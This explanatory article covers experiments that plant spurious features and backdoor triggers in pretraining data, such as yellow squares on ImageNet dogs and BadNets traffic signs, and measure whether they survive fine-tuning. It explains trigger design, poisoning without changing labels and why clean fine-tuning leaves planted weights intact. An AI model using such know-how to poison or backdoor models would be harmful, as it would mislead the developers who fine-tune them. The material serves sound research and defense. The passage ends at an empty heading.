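# Experiments that plant spurious features in pretraining data and test whether they survive fine-tuning

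## How the experiments are built

Developers usually build a machine-learning model in two stages. They first pretrain it on a very large dataset, such as web text or photographs of everyday objects, and then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for the task they care about. Researchers also call these stages upstream and downstream, and they call the pretrained model the source model. Fine-tuning a source model often gives far better accuracy than training on the small dataset alone, but the final model may also keep unwanted behavior learned in pretraining.

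A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. If a model learns to rely on one in pretraining and still does so after fine-tuning, this is called bias transfer. Since 2017 researchers have tested for it by planting a spurious feature in the pretraining data, fine-tuning on data without it, and checking whether the final model still responds to it. Most of the image experiments date from 2017 to 2023, and most of the work on pretrained language models from late 2024 to 2026.

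Suppose a team wants an app to tell dogs from cats and has a few thousand labelled photographs. Many of the dogs are on leashes and almost none of the cats are, so a model could score well by looking for leashes. The team therefore removes every photograph with a leash in it. Too few remain to train an accurate model from scratch, so the team downloads a pretrained source model and fine-tunes it. Nobody on the team has seen the data used to pretrain that model. If those data were full of leashed dogs, the app may still answer "dog" for a cat on a leash, although the team's own data contained no leashes. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) starts from much the same situation, in which a careful researcher cleans a small set of animal pictures, then downloads a model pretrained on a large and possibly proprietary dataset.

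The situation is common. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosts more than two million of them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Large developers again tended to do poorly on training data in the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies on what they disclose.

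### Why a finished model does not reveal where a habit came from

Suppose the team discovers that its app labels leashed cats as dogs. The error may come from the source model. But the cleaned photographs may also contain things that tend to appear with leashes, such as collars or pavements, and the model may have learned to use those cues during fine-tuning. Chance can also contribute, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), a language model still showed a weak trace of its random starting weights while it trained on a large body of web text.

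Current audits have trouble separating possible causes. In *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), a study of medical image models, fine-tuning increased reliance on the patient's age on one set of eye images but not on another. The first set was smaller, and age and disease were also more closely linked in it, so the difference could not be attributed to either factor alone. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in research on memorisation. If a finished language model can recite a sentence, it is hard to tell whether the model memorised it because it is simple or because the training data repeated it.

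In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used existing language models instead of pretraining new ones. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B separately on each model's instruction data, with three random seeds per combination. Across 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. This suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining, but it doesn't show which part of pretraining causes them, since OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their data. A more direct experiment would pretrain the same model on different corpora and then fine-tune the copies identically. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but decided it was too costly.

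Planting a feature is a version of that direct experiment, and most researchers keep it affordable by using small models. They know the cause because they put the feature into the pretraining data themselves, and they control how many examples contain it. They can also train a control model in the same way on the same data without the feature.

The method comes from security research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker hides a small pattern, the trigger, in the training data so that the model later fails whenever the trigger appears. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network on US traffic signs with such a trigger, then retrained it on clean Swedish signs, as a user who downloaded it might. For comparison, they also retrained a US network that had been trained without the trigger.

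### The steps in order

Experimenters first choose a feature that they can add or remove without changing the rest of the input. They also need to know where it already occurs in the data. Gu and colleagues checked that one corner was dark in every original image of a handwritten digit before using a bright pixel there as a trigger. Wei and colleagues deleted 7,540 documents that matched their chosen passages before inserting those passages into the training text of language models, so that text with no insertions would contain no copies.

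How easily a network can pick up the feature also matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this availability and shows that a network can prefer an available feature to a more reliable one that is harder to extract. Experimenters often plant highly available features for this reason. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) used simple coloured or positioned boxes because networks would learn them easily. This makes the experiment sensitive, but a result for a bright box may not hold for subtler habits.

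The experimenters then plant the spurious feature in the pretraining data. In the classic backdoor attack, they add a trigger to some images and also change those images' labels. Salman and colleagues instead added a yellow square to a share of the dog images and left the labels alone, which links the square to dogs while leaving the dataset's other correlations largely intact. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) had already studied this kind of planting, where every altered example still looks correctly labelled to a human, in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*.

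The experimenters then pretrain both twins with the same architecture and settings, ideally repeating this over several random seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and found mostly stable results, but two of the runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, were clear outliers. If a planted twin were such an outlier, experimenters who compared only one pair could mistake its unusual behavior for an effect of the planting. It also helps to test the source model at this point, because if it never learned to use the planted feature, there is no reliance to transfer.

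The experimenters then fine-tune both twins on identical data and run a counterfactual test, in which they add, remove or shuffle the feature in test inputs and leave everything else unchanged. Lubana and colleagues used four versions of each test set. One kept the box where it had been in training, one removed it, one put it in a random place, and one kept the box but replaced the picture behind it with a picture of something else. If a model still gives the box's label in the last version, it must be relying on the box and not the picture.

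Finally, the experimenters compare the model pretrained on data containing the planted feature with an otherwise identical model pretrained on clean data. A response to the feature counts as evidence of transfer only to the extent that the first model shows more of it than the second.

A useful second control is a model trained from scratch on the fine-tuning data alone, which shows whether those data would produce the habit without any pretraining. Salman and colleagues relied on this control when they turned from planted features to habits already present in ordinary models trained on ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, since they had no clean twin for those models. However, Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that models trained from scratch did much worse than fine-tuned ones when data were scarce, so a difference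 between the two may reflect general quality as well as inherited habits. They also compared the gender-biased model with three control models, pretrained on the same collection of face photographs to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead of gender. These are closer to a clean twin, though not identical to one, because the pretraining task differs.

### What may change in fine-tuning, and on which data

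In fixed-feature transfer, the experimenters replace the source model's last layer with a new one that fits the new labels, and train only that layer. The earlier layers still compute whatever they computed before, including any signal for the planted feature, so training can only change how much weight the new layer gives that signal. Freezing is not always complete. Salman and colleagues froze the weights but let the running averages in the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, keep updating. In full-network fine-tuning, every weight may change, so training can in principle remove the network's ability to detect the planted feature.

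Some set-ups fall in between. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of their traffic-sign network, which extract visual patterns, and retrained the three layers after them. The choice of which layers to train also matters when comparing studies that disagree. Wang and Russakovsky, who trained all layers, suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion probably because they froze layers. Freezing can be only part of the explanation, since Salman and colleagues also fine-tuned the full network and still saw some transfer.

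The fine-tuning data may be clean or balanced. Clean data do not contain the planted feature, like the team's photographs after it removed the leashes. A model that labels any animal on a leash a dog makes no mistakes on clean data as a result, so fine-tuning does not directly correct the habit. In balanced data, the feature occurs equally often with every label. If cats wear leashes as often as dogs do, the same model mislabels every leashed cat, and fine-tuning penalizes the habit.

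A dataset can be balanced in this sense even if the feature is not present in half of the examples. One of the face datasets that Salman and colleagues used for fine-tuning contained 1,000 men and 4,000 women labelled young, and the same numbers labelled old. Women outnumber men four to one in both age groups, so gender does not help predict age. For a feature like gender, the closest equivalent to clean data is a set of faces of only one gender.

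### Three things called correlation strength

Papers on bias transfer use "strength" or "correlation" for at least three quantities, and their results look contradictory unless the reader distinguishes them. Two of these quantities describe the pretraining data. Prevalence is the share of examples, either overall or within one class, that carry the planted feature. Predictiveness is how reliably the feature indicates the label when it is present. Hermann and colleagues call this predictivity and, for a continuous feature and a label of +1 or −1, define it as the probability that the two have the same sign, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

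Imagine a pretraining set of 1,000 dogs and 9,000 other animals, into which the experimenters paste leashes:

| Where the leashes go | Prevalence among dogs | Predictiveness for "dog" | Correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dogs | 10% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 500 dogs | 50% | 100% | 0.69 |
| 500 dogs and 500 other animals | 50% | 50% | 0.44 |

A leash always means "dog" in both the first and second rows, yet the ordinary correlation coefficient is more than twice as high in the second. In the third row, a leash is only half as reliable as in the first, but the coefficient is still higher than in the first. A single correlation number therefore combines how common a feature is with how reliably it predicts the label. Salman and colleagues varied what they called the strength of the bias by changing the number of dog images with a yellow square, which changed the square's prevalence but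 not its predictiveness.

The third quantity is the correlation present in the fine-tuning data. Wang and Russakovsky define their "correlation level" for a facial attribute such as blond hair as

N(women with the attribute) / (N(women with the attribute) + N(men with the attribute)).

If 1,000 photographs show the attribute and 800 of them are of women, the level is 80%. When the dataset has equal numbers of men and women overall, a level of 50% means the data is balanced. A high level encourages the model to use gender during fine-tuning, regardless of what happened in pretraining. This is why Wang and Russakovsky could find that a stronger correlation makes transfer more likely while Salman and colleagues, who measured something different at a different stage, found that strength made no difference.

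### Attack success rate

The most common score in the image experiments is the attack success rate, a name left over from the security literature. Salman and colleagues define it for a classifier C and a trigger T as

ASR(C, T) = Pr( C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y ),

where x is an image, y its correct label and T(x) the same image with the trigger added. In words, it is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong once the trigger is there.

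Suppose the planted model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and adding the trigger flips 270 of these to a wrong answer, a rate of 30%. The clean twin also gets 900 right, and the trigger flips 45 of them, a rate of 5%. Since the twin's training data didn't contain the trigger, those errors have some other cause. The trigger may cover part of the object or make the image unlike those in the training data. Only the difference between the two rates, 25 percentage points, is evidence of transfer.

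The correction for the trigger's effect on a clean network can be large. In Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment, the trigger lowered the planted network's average accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%, and the clean network's from 72.7% to 70.2%, so most of the average drop came from the planting. On warning signs, however, the planted network lost 22.6 points and the clean one lost 17.3. Someone who tested only the planted network would have blamed the backdoor for the whole drop, most of which had another cause.

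Rates from different papers are not always comparable. Turner and colleagues use the definition more common in security work, which counts only the triggered images that the model assigns to one class chosen by the attacker, out of all images that do not belong to that class. The broader definition suits transfer better because the class linked to the trigger in pretraining may not exist in the new task. For example, a model fine-tuned to recognise aircraft has no "dog" class. Both definitions need a baseline. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022), which studies models pretrained by filling in hidden parts of pictures, calls it "ASR-Baseline", the rate at which a clean downstream model assigns triggered images to the attacker's class.

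## Why clean data can leave a planted feature untouched: a linear example

Salman and colleagues motivate their experiments with a linear classifier, which is simple enough to show exactly how a planted feature can survive fine-tuning. A reader can check every step of the argument by hand.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input x by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. Suppose a positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "cat". Fine-tuning starts from the source model's weights and adjusts them after each example to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the score is.

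Two losses are common. Squared loss is ½(w·x − y)², where the label y is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. Logistic loss first turns the score into a probability, σ(w·x) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), and compares it with a label of 1 for a dog or 0 for a cat. Their gradients, which give the direction in which the loss rises fastest, are:

- squared loss: (w·x − y) x
- logistic loss: (σ(w·x) − y) x

In both cases the bracket is a single number, the error on that example, and it multiplies the input x. A step of gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, so it changes the weights by a multiple of x. After any number of steps, the weights equal the source weights plus a weighted sum of the fine-tuning inputs. The set of all weighted sums of these inputs is called their span.

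If a direction v is at right angles to every fine-tuning input x, then v·x = 0 and no fine-tuning step can change v·w. The classifier therefore responds to v exactly as it did after pretraining. Salman and colleagues say that they minimise squared loss but write out the gradient of logistic loss. The argument works for either.

They also assume that there are fewer fine-tuning examples than input dimensions. This is realistic for images. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a few thousand pictures leave most directions outside their span. But if a planted feature's coordinate is zero in every clean example, the feature stays outside the span and can survive however many clean examples there are.

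For squared loss there is also an exact formula for where fine-tuning ends up. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, state it for a model that learned its source task perfectly and then fits the new examples with no error:

final weights = P⊥ θ_S + P∥ θ_T

Here θ_S is the source model's weights and θ_T the correct weights for the new task. P∥ keeps the part of a vector inside the span of the fine-tuning inputs, and P⊥ keeps the part outside it. Fine-tuning therefore learns the new task inside the span and leaves the old weights unchanged outside it. In the formula for expected test error, a leftover weight contributes only to the extent that the test inputs vary in its direction. If the test set is as clean as the fine-tuning set, a leftover trigger weight adds nothing to the error, so ordinary test accuracy cannot reveal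 it.

### Three weights and one trigger

The numbers in this example are invented. Each picture has three coordinates. Shape is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. Colour is +1 or −1 and is unrelated to the label. The trigger is 1 if the planted feature is present and 0 otherwise. After pretraining, the model's weights are 0.6 on shape, 0.4 on colour and 2 on the trigger.

Take a clean picture of a cat with coordinates (−1, +1, 0). Its score is −0.2. With a step size of 0.1, one step changes the weights as follows:

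| | Shape | Colour | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source weights | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| After one step, squared loss | 0.68 | 0.32 | 2 |
| After one step, logistic loss | 0.645 | 0.355 | 2 |

Both losses raise the weight on shape and lower the weight on colour. Neither changes the trigger weight, because its gradient is the error times the trigger input, which is zero in clean data.

Suppose fine-tuning continues with logistic loss, and each step averages over equal numbers of dogs and cats in both colours. After a little over twenty steps, the weights are about 1.25, 0.25 and 2. A cat at (−1, −1, 0) now scores −1.5 and is correctly classified as a cat. Adding the trigger raises the score by 2, to +0.5, so the cat is classified as a dog. In a clean twin with a trigger weight of 0, adding the trigger would leave the score at −1.5.

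Even a million more clean pictures would leave the trigger weight at 2, but training on them can change whether the trigger flips an answer. With squared loss, the weights on shape and colour settle at 1 and 0, so every cat scores −1 and the trigger always moves it to +1. With logistic loss, the weights on data like these keep growing, because larger margins always reduce the loss a little further. After about 80 steps every clean cat scores below −2, so the trigger still adds 2 to the score but can no longer flip any of them. An attack success rate counts only flipped answers, so it could fall to zero here while the planted weight remained intact.

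### Weight decay

Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step whether or not the data involve it. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.01, each step multiplies the trigger weight by 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999. After 1,000 steps the weight is

2 × 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.74.

If the cat's clean score is still −1.5, the trigger now raises it only to −0.76, and the answer stays "cat". The trigger had already stopped flipping the answer after 288 steps, when its weight dropped below 1.5. Decay also shrinks the shape weight, but training on the clean data keeps raising it again.

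How much this helps depends on the step size, the decay and the number of steps, and typical fine-tuning runs can be far too short for it to have much effect. For one experiment on photographs of cats and dogs, Salman and colleagues list a peak step size of 0.005, a decay of 0.00005 and 25 passes over 970 images in batches of 256, which is about 100 steps. Even with momentum making each step roughly ten times as effective, decay alone would reduce a weight of 2 only to about 1.9995.

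Long training runs are different. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied how language models forget benchmark questions that had leaked into their pretraining data. They calculated how much weight decay alone would shrink the effect of early training by the end of a run, and found that the models forgot faster than this calculation predicted. This makes sense because decay is the only thing that weakens an untouched weight in the linear example, whereas in a real network new data also overwrite some of what came before.

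Some common methods remove even this slow correction. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) describes a form of decay that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values instead of towards zero. This decay would not change a trigger weight that is still at its pretrained value of 2. LoRA, a popular and efficient way to fine-tune large models, has a similar effect. It freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them, as *HRP* (2025) explains. The addition starts at zero, and according to *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (2025), practitioners typically apply weight decay when they train it. Decay shrinks the addition, which moves the model back towards its pretrained weights, including any planted one.

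### What balanced data add

Balanced data, in which half of the dogs and half of the cats carry the trigger, give the trigger weight a gradient that clean data lack. In a classifier with weights 1.25, 0.25 and 2, where the last is the trigger weight, a cat at (−1, −1, 1) scores +0.5, which is wrong, and one gradient step on the logistic loss lowers the trigger weight by 0.062. A dog at (+1, +1, 1) scores +3.5, which is right, and raises the weight by only 0.003. The two effects cancel only when the trigger weight reaches zero.

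With squared loss, a single cat with the trigger would in principle be enough to remove the planted feature. The clean pictures fix the weights on shape and colour at 1 and 0, so this cat scores −1 only if the trigger weight is zero.

This result relies on labels without noise. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, analyse a slightly richer model in which each weight is the product of two trained numbers. Every coordinate varies at random in their fine-tuning data, so an irrelevant one is present but predicts nothing, much as in balanced data. They show that training from pretrained weights favours solutions that reuse the old coordinates. A new coordinate incurs a penalty proportional to its weight. The penalty is twice as large for an inherited coordinate whose sign is reversed, and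 zero for one that keeps its sign.

Without noise, training on enough examples still removes the irrelevant coordinates. With noisy labels, training has to stop early to avoid fitting the noise, and inherited irrelevant coordinates can remain at that point. Declèves and colleagues note that a larger sample does not in general guarantee that these coordinates will be removed. But their bound on the total error shrinks as the sample grows, so with enough data any leftover weight should be small, though it may never be exactly zero.

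### Why frozen features can defeat balanced data

So far the fine-tuned classifier has started from its old weights. Fixed-feature transfer replaces the last layer with a randomly initialized one, so a trigger weight of 2 in the old layer would be lost. If the model still relies on the trigger after transfer, it must be doing so through the frozen features.

Suppose the source network computes two features, colour and a mix of shape plus twice the trigger. A new last layer that gives the mixed feature weight *a* adds *a* × shape + 2*a* × trigger to the score, so the trigger always counts twice as much as shape. The layer can ignore the trigger only if *a* is zero, but then it ignores shape as well.

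| Picture | Shape | Trigger | Mixed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog without trigger | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Dog with trigger | +1 | 1 | +3 |
| Cat without trigger | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cat with trigger | −1 | 1 | +1 |

A dog without the trigger and a cat with it have the same mixed feature. If they also have the same colour, the last layer receives identical inputs for both and must give the same answer. When the four kinds of picture are equally common, the last layer can classify at most 75% of them correctly, however many balanced examples it is trained on. If the earlier layers could also change, the network could reach 100%.

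Balanced data still weaken the model's reliance on the trigger. On clean data, squared loss gives the mixed feature a weight of 1, and the trigger moves a cat from −1 to +1. On balanced data the best weight is 1/3, and the trigger moves the cat from −1/3 to +1/3. The score changes less, but the answer still flips. This would explain why Salman and colleagues found that, on images with frozen features, balanced data reduced bias transfer but did not fully remove it.

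Shachaf and colleagues prove an extreme version for deep linear networks, which are stacks of linear layers with no nonlinearities between them. If such a network has one output and starts pretraining from very small weights, its first layer ends up passing on little more than the source model's score. If that layer is then frozen, fine-tuning can only rescale the source model, and more data cannot reduce the error. They suggest that larger starting weights, or pretraining on several tasks, may avoid the problem.

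Real networks usually keep more separate features than this. Suppose the source network also had a third feature that contained only the trigger. A new last layer could then recover shape by subtracting twice that feature from the mixed one. Training on balanced data would lead to this solution, but training on clean data would leave the third feature's weight at its random starting value, because the feature would be zero in every example. This is the span argument applied to features instead of pixels.

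There is good evidence that networks often keep the real feature in recoverable form. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) trained image classifiers on data with strong spurious correlations. Even when a classifier got every image in its worst group wrong, a new linear layer could recover the real feature from its frozen representation. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining the last layer helped mainly when the new data were better balanced than the old. It also notes that success depends on the network having learned both the real and the spurious feature. This condition can fail because, according to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the real feature well only if that feature is a much less noisy guide to the label than the spurious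 one. These papers retrain on the original task, so they are better evidence of what frozen features can contain than of how transfer to a new task will use that information.

Whitening features gives them equal variance and removes correlations between them. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) found that whitening features before training a linear layer improved accuracy on the worst-performing group in two image benchmarks but made no significant difference in a text benchmark.

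### What the example leaves out

Fine-tuning a deep network can change its features, so a planted response can change even if no fine-tuning input contains the trigger. Shachaf and colleagues show how this happens in deep linear networks trained with squared loss. The part of the source model outside the span of the fine-tuning inputs keeps its direction, but because the layers multiply one another, its size changes with the rest of the model. Starting from the weights 0.6, 0.4 and 2, their formula gives a final trigger weight of about 2.09 with two layers and 2.77 in the limit of infinite depth. In this example, clean data would make the classifier more sensitive to the trigger. If the new task required smaller weights than the old one, the same formula would make the classifier less sensitive.

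Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, study a two-layer linear network with a new last layer. As in the simple case, the first layer's response to a direction that the fine-tuning data does not span stays fixed, but the last layer, which reads this response, keeps changing. In their experiments with image networks, fine-tuning changed features more for images that resembled the fine-tuning data than for images that did not. Some of the linear result therefore seems to carry over to these networks, but only as a tendency.

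How much fine-tuning changes the features also depends on how the network's weights were initialized before pretraining. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) find that the fine-tuned model depends heavily on what it learned in pretraining in some settings and hardly at all in others. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers let their networks reuse pretrained features and keep refining them. Two pretrained models with the same planted feature could therefore respond differently to fine-tuning on the same clean data.

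The other simplification is that the trigger coordinate is exactly zero. Real spurious features overlap with things that occur in the fine-tuning data. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) models a network's features as directions in a hidden layer. In this model, a feature that never occurs in the new task receives no gradient and fades only through weight decay, as in the example above. Features that occur in both tasks do change, and they can change most when the two tasks link them to opposite answers. A photograph without a leash may still contain a rope or a garden hose, which activates some of the same features. Fine-tuning will tend to weaken the link between leashes and dogs if the rope or hose lies next to a cat, and may strengthen that link if it lies next to a dog.

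## A yellow square on ImageNet's dogs

The linear example predicts that a planted feature can outlast fine-tuning on clean data. Gu and colleagues tested this in 2017 on a real network that finds and classifies road signs in pictures from a car's camera. Their US dataset had 8,612 images, and the network sorted signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each copied sign, and gave each copy a random wrong label. The planted network classified 86.4% of unmarked US signs correctly but only 1.3% of marked ones. The square lowered the clean twin's accuracy only from 90.0% to 82.0%.

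They then adapted what appears to be the same planted network to Swedish signs. They kept its convolutional layers, widened the output from three classes to five, and trained the three fully connected layers from scratch on Swedish images without the square. They did the same with the clean twin. The table gives both networks' accuracy in per cent. The last column subtracts the clean twin's loss from the planted network's loss.

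| Swedish signs | Clean twin, no square | Clean twin, square | Planted, no square | Planted, square | Extra loss in planted network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 69.5 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 62.4 | 14.0 |
| Mandatory | 55.3 | 50.5 | 69.0 | 46.7 | 17.5 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 77.5 | 4.0 |
| Warning | 68.1 | 50.8 | 63.5 | 40.9 | 5.3 |
| Other | 59.3 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 14.8 |
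| Average | 72.7 | 70.2 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 10.8 |

After fine-tuning, planting the trigger reduced accuracy on marked signs by an average of 10.8 points, compared with 77.1 points on the original US task. Most of the effect disappeared, but what remained is still several times the drop in the clean twin's accuracy. The figures for single classes are less reliable. Even without the square, the network with the planted trigger is almost 14 points more accurate on mandatory signs, for no obvious reason. The results come from one network of each kind, so they don't show how much accuracy varies from run to run.

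Part of the remaining effect comes from neurons that detect the square. Fine-tuning did not change the last convolutional layer, where Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that fired only when the square was present. The same neurons fired for Swedish signs with the square. If clean Swedish signs barely activate these neurons, the new layers' weights on them stay close to their random starting values, and a square would shift the prediction in an arbitrary direction.

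That explanation is an inference from the linear example, but it fits the results of a further test, in which Gu and colleagues amplified these neurons by multiplying their input weights before fine-tuning. A factor of 10 lowered accuracy on marked Swedish signs from 61.6% to 49.7%, and a factor of 100 lowered it to 30.8%. Accuracy on unmarked signs also fell, to 71.3% and 59.4% respectively, so the neurons must have been at least slightly active on clean images. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract also comes from an amplified network, which used a factor of 20 and classified 45.1% of marked signs correctly, about 25 points below the clean twin. Without amplification, the drop was less than half as large.

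### Marking the dogs

In the road-sign network's training data, the marked copies had random labels, so the square predicted no particular class, only that the obvious answer was wrong. A spurious feature in ordinary data usually appears with a correct label. In 2022, Salman and colleagues came closer to that case by adding a yellow square to ImageNet's dog images and leaving the labels unchanged.

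The researchers used ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, 118 of which are kinds of dog. They pasted a yellow square on a fraction of the dog photographs and trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, from scratch. In their example, the fraction is 10%, which is roughly 15,000 photographs, or 1.2% of the dataset.

The square always indicated a dog, but the training labels were the individual classes. A network that used only the square would have to guess among 118 kinds of dog and would be right less than 1% of the time. The source models still became sensitive to the square, perhaps because a patch of bright colour is so easy to detect.

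One pretraining run took about an hour on a single graphics processor, which made it practical to train matching models on clean data, vary the number of marked dogs and repeat the experiments five times. The error bars cover both the source models and the fine-tuned ones, which suggests that the repeats included pretraining too.

Salman and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on standard image datasets that contained no squares. They list eleven, ranging in size from 2,040 photographs of flowers to 75,750 of food. To test the final models, they added the square to images and measured the attack success rate. They report these rates only in charts, so the paper is better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size.

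### Frozen layers and full fine-tuning

With every layer frozen except the last, the square caused more errors in the planted models than in their clean counterparts across the target datasets. This is the most consistent result in the study.

The attack success rate counts every kind of wrong answer, so it leaves open what exactly the models inherited. The new last layer may reuse features that respond to both dogs and squares, in which case the square should push answers towards dogs or whichever classes in the new task resemble them. But the frozen layers may also contain features that respond only to the square. The errors would then be arbitrary and unrelated to dogs, as in the road-sign network.

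Two of the target datasets could help separate these cases. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, includes dogs, and Oxford-IIIT Pets contains only cats and dogs. If the square made models mistake cats for dogs much more often than dogs for cats, the association itself would have transferred. Salman and colleagues report only the overall rate for the square, although they examined which classes were predicted more often when they tested natural features in the same paper.

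A more recent test with faces also suggests that frozen layers can affect a new task. *BiasFlow* (2026) describes a network trained to recognise blond hair on data in which hair colour and gender were linked. The experimenters froze it and trained a new last layer to detect smiles. They compared this with a network whose first stage of training combined a penalty meant to weaken its gender signal with GroupDRO, a method that gives extra weight to the group with the highest loss. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 74.0% to 79.6%, and overall accuracy from 80.4% to 82.4%. But the smile data were also biased, so the network could have learned some of its reliance on gender during fine-tuning. *BiasFlow* does not claim to have established the cause of the gain.

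When Salman and colleagues let every layer change, the square still caused more errors in the planted models than in their twins, but the difference was smaller. We would expect this if fine-tuning overwrites some of the features that detect the square. Full-network fine-tuning also usually gives better accuracy than training only the last layer, according to Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, a post about earlier work by Salman and others. A developer who can train the whole network therefore has two reasons to do so.

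It is unclear how much safer full-network fine-tuning is, because Salman and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for both kinds of fine-tuning. A learning rate that suits one new layer may be high for a whole pretrained network. If theirs was, it would have erased more of the old features than a lower rate, and their experiment would understate how much of the square's effect usually survives. If it was low for full-network training, the experiment would overstate how much survives. Trying several learning rates for each method would have settled this.

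The two methods' rates also cover different sets of images, since only correctly classified images count. A more accurate model gets some harder images right, and those may be easier to flip. Comparing each planted model with a twin fine-tuned by the same method is therefore safer than comparing raw rates across methods.

### How many dogs carried the square

Salman and colleagues also varied the share of images with the square. The attack succeeded more often in source models trained on more marked dogs. Gu and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in networks that classify handwritten digits. Their trigger already worked when marked images made up 10% of the training data, and it became more reliable with a larger share.

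This pattern disappeared after fine-tuning. The square still caused extra errors when only a small percentage of the source images had carried it, but the error rate showed no clear trend as that percentage rose. Salman and colleagues tested this on only one target dataset, CIFAR-10. They call the result surprising and conclude that the strength of the correlation "does not impact the sensitivity of the final transfer model".

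The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. The square appeared only on dogs, so marking more of them made the square more common but left it 100% predictive of dogs.

Testing predictiveness would have required putting squares on other images too. Suppose the experiment had marked 10% of the dogs and 10% of everything else. A marked image would then be a dog about 12% of the time, the same as any other image, and the network would gain nothing by using the square. Marking 10% of the dogs and an equal number of other images would give an intermediate case, in which half the marked images are dogs. The fine-tuned model probably wouldn't respond equally strongly to the square in all of these cases, but the experiment has no data on this.

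Even for prevalence, the result cannot hold down to zero, because a source model trained with no squares is the clean twin, which has no planted response to pass on. Transfer must therefore rise between zero and the smallest share that Salman and colleagues tested, so they found at most a plateau across the shares they tested. Their introduction says that planting "just a few images" can be enough, but that is few relative to the size of ImageNet, where 1% of the dogs is already about 1,500 photographs. They also cropped the training images at random, so if they pasted the squares before cropping, fewer squares reached the network than the nominal share suggests.

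Both methods of fine-tuning start by replacing the old last layer, as Microsoft explains. This could plausibly explain a plateau. Marking more dogs may mostly strengthen the old layer's link between the square and the dog classes, which is lost when the layer is replaced. The earlier layers can still detect a yellow square, but a network may need relatively few examples to learn that. If so, the source model's errors would keep rising with prevalence while the fine-tuned model's errors stayed flat, which matches the charts.

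The road-sign experiment also fits this account. When Gu and colleagues amplified the neurons that detected the square, errors after fine-tuning rose sharply, even though the number of marked training images was the same. So a feature's strength can matter if strength means how strongly the retained layers respond to it. The missing trend could also be due to chance. Five runs on one target dataset could easily hide a moderate trend, so the lack of a clear one doesn't show that there is none.

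### Squares on every class

Salman and colleagues also balanced the target data by adding the square to images uniformly across the classes. Models pretrained with the square remained sensitive to it when fine-tuned with frozen layers, but fine-tuning all layers on the balanced data removed the effect. Both results are consistent with the earlier example of a mixed feature.

However, balanced data include images with squares, so fine-tuning on them teaches any network to cope with a yellow square in the corner, whether or not it saw squares in pretraining. This also removes errors that were not inherited from pretraining. A planted model fine-tuned on balanced data could therefore make fewer errors with the square than a clean twin fine-tuned on clean data, even if it retained some inherited sensitivity. It should be compared with a clean twin fine-tuned on the same balanced data.

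The finding for full-network fine-tuning is consistent with later work by Wang and Russakovsky, who also trained every layer but studied natural attributes. They found that relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data could correct an inherited bias.

A developer can balance the fine-tuning data only for a spurious feature they know about. Pasting yellow squares on a few thousand pictures takes almost no effort, but someone who downloaded a model pretrained with the planted square would have no reason to do it.

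### Architecture, normalisation and dataset size

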